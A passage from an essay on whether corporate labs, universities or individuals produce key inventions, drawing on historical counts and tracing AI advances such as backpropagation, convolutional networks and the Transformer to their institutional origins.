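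Bell Labs seems to have been exceptional, not just lucky. Edgerton's list of Nobel Prizes for work done in companies includes 12 in physics up to 2000, and six of those were for work at Bell Labs. If 12 prizes were distributed at random among 20 equally good laboratories, the chance that any one of them would get at least six is about 1 in 4,500. Bell Labs was larger than most, which explains some of its success. But such an exceptional laboratory is a poor guide to what companies do in general, so we need counts across many companies.

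### Sixty-one inventions

The best-known count is in Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman's *The Sources of Invention* (1969, first published 1958). Jewkes, an Oxford economist, doubted the common view that large research institutions had replaced the individual inventor. He and his colleagues picked 61 inventions, from acrylic fibres to the zip fastener, as a cross-section of the century's technical progress and traced who had done the early work on each.

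More than half of the 61 inventions came from individuals, according to Jewkes's own summary, FEE's *The Sources of Invention* (1958). Two musicians worked out the basis of Kodachrome film, and a watch repairer invented the self-winding wristwatch. People outside the aircraft engine industry developed the jet engine in Britain and Germany at almost the same time, and the engine makers came in later. Large firms produced others, including nylon, polyethylene and the transistor. The transistor is the only one of the 61 that the summary credits to Bell Labs. In a few cases an idea passed from a university to a company. For example, Du Pont developed neoprene, a synthetic rubber, from the observations of a priest who taught chemistry at an American university.

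Jewkes thought that established organisations would always be tempted "to take the smaller risks and more prudent routes". Nearly seventy years later, people make the same complaint about AI companies.

The count is less surprising given the patent records. Hintz's *Independent Inventors in an Era of Burgeoning R&D* reports that American patents granted to individuals outnumbered those granted to companies until the early 1930s, and still made up nearly half of the total through the 1950s. If individuals received about half of all patents and produced a little over half of the important inventions, they may have produced only about as many important inventions per patent as companies did.

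A bigger problem for comparing universities with companies is that Jewkes counted university researchers as individuals, because they chose their own work. His list includes insulin, penicillin, streptomycin and the cyclotron, which all came largely out of universities or medical schools. This grouping makes sense for asking whether inventors need freedom, but a reader who wants to know who employed them would have to go through the 61 cases again.

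Two other features of the list favour individuals. It covers the first half of the century, and Edgerton points out that corporate laboratories became prominent only after 1945. The safety razor, the gyrocompass and Bakelite all date from before the First World War, when few companies had a research laboratory. Jewkes also deliberately left out development, where companies spent most of their money. Counting the people who made penicillin in bulk, for example, would give a different answer from counting those who discovered it.

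*Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) argues that as inventors become more specialised, their knowledge has to be combined, and that industrial laboratories made this easier. It finds that the arrival of these laboratories changed who invented in the United States, what they invented and where. This is compatible with Jewkes's count, since a new way of organising research can matter a great deal before it accounts for most inventions.

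### Award-winning products since 1971

A later count, Block and Keller's *Where Do Innovations Come From?* (2008), reached a different result. R&D Magazine honours 100 new products each year. Block and Keller took the lists from three randomly chosen years in each decade from the 1970s to the 2000s and recorded which organisations had developed each of the 1,200 products.

| American winners | 1971 | 2006 |
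|---|---|---|
| All | 97 | 88 |
| Developed by private companies without a public partner | 83 | 27 |
| Developed by a Fortune 500 company alone | 38 | 2 |

Federal laboratories, often working with a company, took over much of the large firms' share and were winning about 35 awards a year by the end of the period. Young companies that university or government scientists had started with federal support won another eight or so a year. Universities received relatively few awards directly, partly because Block and Keller credited projects involving both a university and a federal laboratory to the laboratory.

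Organisations nominate themselves for these awards, juries like clever gadgets, and secret weapons can't be entered, but none of that obviously explains a fall from 38 to 2. The more serious limit is that an award goes to whoever finished the product. Block and Keller compare an award to the tip of an iceberg, and say that studies of particular inventions tend to find the foundational work in university laboratories. Edgerton insists that most invention happens far from universities, which can also be true because most inventions aren't foundational.

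### The "tire tracks" charts

In computing, committees of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have tried to chart both the visible advances and the research behind them. Their chart dates from 1995 and is called "tire tracks" because of how it looks. In the version from the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012), each field of research has a red line for university work, mostly federally funded, and a blue line for company research. A green line begins when an industry passes $1 billion in annual revenue. Arrows between the lines show where ideas or people moved.

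Research usually continues for decades before it makes money, and ideas move both ways between universities and companies. Researchers with military funding left universities to found Qualcomm, which turned an anti-jamming technique from the Second World War into a standard for mobile phones. University researchers began the work on sending several radio signals at once through multiple antennas, and Bell Labs took it further. In the other direction, companies worked on virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. Academics reinvented the idea in the 1990s, and cloud computing now depends on it.

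The charts have the same fault as the laboratory histories, because each committee starts with a successful industry and works backwards. A field that received thirty years of grants but never led to an industry has no green line and probably doesn't appear on the chart at all. The committees also chose which arrows to draw. The National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020) says in a footnote that the supporting documentation for the reports before 2012 was not kept, though the 2020 report includes its own in an appendix.

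According to a National Academies account, people used the charts in presentations to Congress to counter the belief that the computing industry needs no help from publicly funded research. The Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government* cites Jewkes's count against the idea that government must take the lead in research. Neither use makes the evidence wrong, but each side chose the count that supported its position.

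How successful a field looks also depends on the date of the chart. In 2012 the committee linked three companies, iRobot, Nuance and Intuitive Surgical, to research on artificial intelligence and robotics. Their combined revenue was about $3.5 billion, less than 1 percent of the total for all the companies on the chart. Judged by those results, AI research would have seemed a modest success at best. By 2020 the committee was using neural networks as its main example of a field that had revived.

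### What the division of labour lost

As American companies cut back their own research, they came to depend on what Arora and colleagues call a division of labour, in which universities do research, large companies do development, and start-ups and university licensing offices are supposed to connect them. Universities' share of American basic and applied research rose from 24 percent in 1985 to 34 percent in 2015. Outside the life sciences, the average listed company with a substantial research budget published about 20 scientific papers a year in the 1980s and about 10 in the 2000s, while its patents rose from about 10 a year to more than 70. In the 1960s Du Pont's central laboratory published more papers in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined, but Du Pont closed it in 2016.

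Imitation had become faster. Andrew Odlyzko, a former Bell Labs researcher quoted by Arora and colleagues, contrasts xerography with high-temperature superconductivity. When Xerox introduced its copier in 1950, hardly anyone else was interested, and the company had time to patent all the related techniques. When IBM's Zurich laboratory announced its superconductors in 1987, other groups made important discoveries of their own within weeks. Antitrust enforcement had also relaxed, so large companies that wanted something new could buy smaller ones.

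Arora and colleagues think this division has a drawback because university results are rarely ready to use. A central corporate laboratory could put physicists, chemists and engineers to work on one practical problem, as Bell Labs did with the transistor. Professors have less reason to assemble such a group, and start-ups can't afford one.

A comparison of papers reporting the same discovery, one from a company and one from a university, found that the company paper was 23 percent more likely to be cited by later inventors. In machine learning, large companies wrote 12 percent of the papers at five leading conferences between 2011 and 2018, but 32 percent of those cited in patents. Most patents belong to companies, so companies citing their own papers may explain some of the difference. The evidence still suggests that a discovery's usefulness depends partly on where it is made.

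The evidence that the decline of corporate research helped slow the economy is much weaker. American output per hour grew 2.8 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 and 1.6 percent afterwards. The rise and fall of the laboratories could explain this, but so could many other things. Not every industry divided its labour this way, either. Drug companies publish more than they used to. Patents protect drugs unusually well, and federal spending on medical research rose from $2.5 billion in 1980 to $29 billion in 2015.

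AI was the other exception. In 2019, Arora and colleagues used Google as an example of what a large laboratory can still do. Google had more than 1,700 AI researchers, its own chips, and a collection of 300 million labelled images when the best-known public one had about a million. They thought neither universities nor start-ups would have matched its output. A year later OpenAI, then four years old, released GPT-3. It had Microsoft's money and computers by then, so the work did need a large company's resources, as Arora and colleagues had argued, but it didn't have to happen inside one.

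### Ten advances behind today's AI

Jewkes drew up a list of inventions and then looked up the inventors' employers, but nobody seems to have done this for AI methods. Ten methods that current language and image systems use or grew out of can serve as a small substitute. The year of wide use is when a method became standard in its field or part of a product with millions of users, though some of these dates could be argued to be a few years earlier or later.

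| Advance and year of main paper | Researchers' employer | Main funder | Years until wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers (1986) | University of California, San Diego; Carnegie Mellon | System Development Foundation; US Navy | 26 |
| Convolutional networks, for images (1989) | Bell Labs | AT&T | 23 |
| Long short-term memory, for speech and text (1997) | Technical University of Munich; IDSIA, a Swiss institute | German Research Foundation | 18 |
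| The 2012 ImageNet result, in image recognition | University of Toronto | Canadian public agencies | 1 |
| Attention in translation (2014) | University of Montreal | Canadian public agencies | 2 |
| Diffusion models, which make images by removing noise (2015) | Stanford; University of California, Berkeley | US Navy; charitable foundations | 7 |
| Residual networks, which make very deep networks trainable (2015) | Microsoft | Microsoft | 1 |
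| The Transformer (2017) | Google | Google | 2 |
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI; DeepMind | OpenAI's donors; Google's parent company | 5 |
| Scaling laws, which predict the gain from larger models (2020) | OpenAI | OpenAI's investors | Under 1 |

Five of the advances came from academic labs and public institutes, and five came from companies. The even split depends on which advances are listed. Adding dropout and the Adam training procedure would raise the academic count, and adding batch normalisation, a training technique from Google, would raise the company count. Like the charts and the laboratory histories, the list includes only successful work.

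The waiting times differ more by date than by employer. The wait was at least 18 years for all three methods from before 2000, including the one from Bell Labs, and no more than seven for any method since 2012. Faster chips and larger datasets explain much of the difference, because researchers couldn't show what the older methods could do until both existed. An employer would have had to wait about twenty years in 1990, compared with two or three in 2015.

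### Neural networks in the unpopular decades

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. The perceptron multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a mathematical study of what such a machine could not do.

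The simplest case is a unit with weights a and b and threshold t that should switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so a and b are each greater than t. But then a + b is also greater than t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. A network with a second layer can do it, but no way to train one was widely known, and interest and funding declined.

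Backpropagation was the way to train a neural network. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and working back. Suppose a network multiplies its input, 1, by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3, giving 6 when the right answer is 5. The squared error is 1. A small increase in the first weight would raise the squared error by about six times that increase, and a small increase in the second would raise it by about four times. If the program lowers the weights in those proportions, to 1.94 and 2.96, the answer becomes 5.74 and the squared error falls to 0.55. The program then repeats the process.

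A Finnish student published the method underlying backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos's 1974 Harvard thesis proposed using it to train neural networks. Few people noticed until David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that it could make a network learn useful features for itself.

The next large step came from a company. LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988 and trained a network to read handwritten postcodes. Each unit took its input from a small patch of the image, and units shared weights, so the network could recognise a stroke learned in one place when it appeared in another. The network had about 65,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate weights to learn. By 1998 a later version was reading several million bank cheques a day.

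AT&T broke itself up at about the time the cheque reader went into service. LeCun has said that the researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers went to Lucent, and the patent on convolutional networks went to NCR, which made cash machines. The project ended even though it worked and customers were using it. Something similar happened to IBM's speech group, though the cause there was a financial crisis.

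Meanwhile, most of the field had moved to other methods. One of the most successful, the support vector machine, came from the same Bell Labs department as LeCun's network. It needed less data and had a clearer theory, so researchers had good reasons to switch.

Hinton, by then at Toronto, kept working on neural networks, as did Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and LeCun, who moved to New York University in 2003. Canada's research funding system suited Hinton and Bengio. Its main science agency gives professors grants for a general programme of work, usually for five years, and more than half of applicants get one. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research agreed to support a small group around Hinton that met regularly. In 2006 Hinton and his student Ruslan Salakhutdinov published a better way to train networks with many layers.

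Reviewers did not always welcome neural network research, even when the results were good. Early in 2012, LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading computer vision conference and told the organisers that he found the reviews ridiculous, because his network had matched or beaten the best results on standard tests. Rejected authors often feel this way, but later that year a neural network won the ImageNet image recognition competition by a wide margin.

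That autumn Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a network in the annual ImageNet contest. Given five guesses at what a photograph showed, it was wrong 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. It was a convolutional network, LeCun's method, trained with backpropagation on 1.2 million images that academics led by Fei-Fei Li had assembled. Training took five or six days on two graphics chips that Nvidia had developed for video games. Google bought Hinton's new company a few months later.

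Universities kept neural network research going because a professor with tenure and a modest grant can work on an unfashionable idea without colleagues' approval. The same freedom also protects work on many ideas that never come back into favor, and nobody has counted them. Neural network research also depended on students willing to do a doctorate on an unpopular subject, and we hear only from those for whom it turned out well.

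### The Transformer at Google

The Transformer started with a practical problem. In 2016 Google Translate switched to a system built on long short-term memory, which processed a sentence one word at a time. The system couldn't start on a word until it had finished the one before, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once was idle much of the time.

Bengio's group in Montreal had already added attention to such systems. For each word of a translation, their program used the whole original sentence and gave more weight to the parts most relevant to that word. Jakob Uszkoreit, a researcher at Google, suggested that a system might be able to translate using attention alone, without the word-by-word reading.

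In the design that he and seven colleagues published in 2017, each word has three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. If Q, K and V hold these lists for every word, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The product QKᵀ gives each pair of words a score for how relevant one is to the other. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large, and softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1. For example, if "it" in "the cup fell and it broke" has a score of 2 with "cup" and 0 with "fell" and "broke" after the division, the shares are about 79, 11 and 11 percent, ignoring the other words. The new description of "it" therefore comes mostly from the value for "cup". For a sentence of thirty words, the chip can compute all 900 scores together.

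The model beat the best existing systems at translating English into German. Its largest version trained in three and a half days on eight chips, which many university groups could have managed, but the experiments leading up to it would have been harder for them. The team tried many variants in a few months, with plenty of chips and good engineers close by, so computing power probably mattered more for the speed of the search than for the size of the final model.

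Most of the Transformer's components came from outside Google. Attention came from the University of Montreal, and the method for splitting rare words into smaller units came from Edinburgh. Dropout and layer normalisation, two techniques that make training more reliable, came from Toronto, and the Adam optimiser came from Amsterdam and Toronto. Microsoft developed the shortcut connections between layers. Google's researchers saw that attention could replace recurrence, which was then widely considered essential, and made the combination work.

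"Attention Is All You Need" doesn't fit the claim that companies protect what they already have. Google had only just put the old design into its translation service, yet it let a small team spend months on a replacement and then publish it. RCA, by contrast, would not back a display that threatened its picture tubes. But Google lost nothing by improving its translations. A new kind of search or a chatbot might have hurt its advertising, and Google moved more slowly on those. By the end of 2023 all eight authors had left, seven of them to start companies.

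### A relay, with exceptions

These stories suggest that universities keep working on ideas until companies can scale them. Five of the ten methods fit this pattern well: backpropagation, long short-term memory, attention, diffusion models and the 2012 ImageNet result. Liang and colleagues suggest this happens because academics can work on problems companies don't yet value.

The other five started in companies, but several have earlier academic roots. The Transformer builds on Montreal's attention mechanism. Residual networks closely resemble a design from the Swiss institute that helped produce long short-term memory, and researchers at several universities had trained machines on human feedback before OpenAI and DeepMind did. Tracing an advance back far enough nearly always leads to a university, because academics have written most of the published research. The scaling laws are an exception,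 because a team at Bell Labs, a corporate laboratory, was already fitting curves to small training runs in 1993 to predict how well larger ones would do.

A company developed convolutional networks, universities kept working on them after the company lost interest, and other companies scaled them up. Virtual machines followed the same path. In these cases, universities seem to have continued research on an idea until companies took it up again, regardless of where it began.

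Researchers also don't divide neatly between universities and companies. For years Hinton worked for both the University of Toronto and Google, and LeCun for both New York University and Facebook. Some academic work since 2020 has also reached companies quickly. Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, which speeds up the Transformer's main calculation, in 2022, and a simpler way of training on human preferences in 2023. Frontier labs and other model developers were using each within about a year. Both methods improved what companies were already building, which is closer to supplying parts than to keeping an unpopular idea alive.

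Passing research between industry and universities also requires both sides to publish. After AT&T dropped convolutional networks, other researchers could build on them because LeCun's papers were public, even though NCR held the patent until it expired in 2007. Frontier labs now share much less of their research. If one abandons a promising idea without publishing it, universities cannot continue the work.
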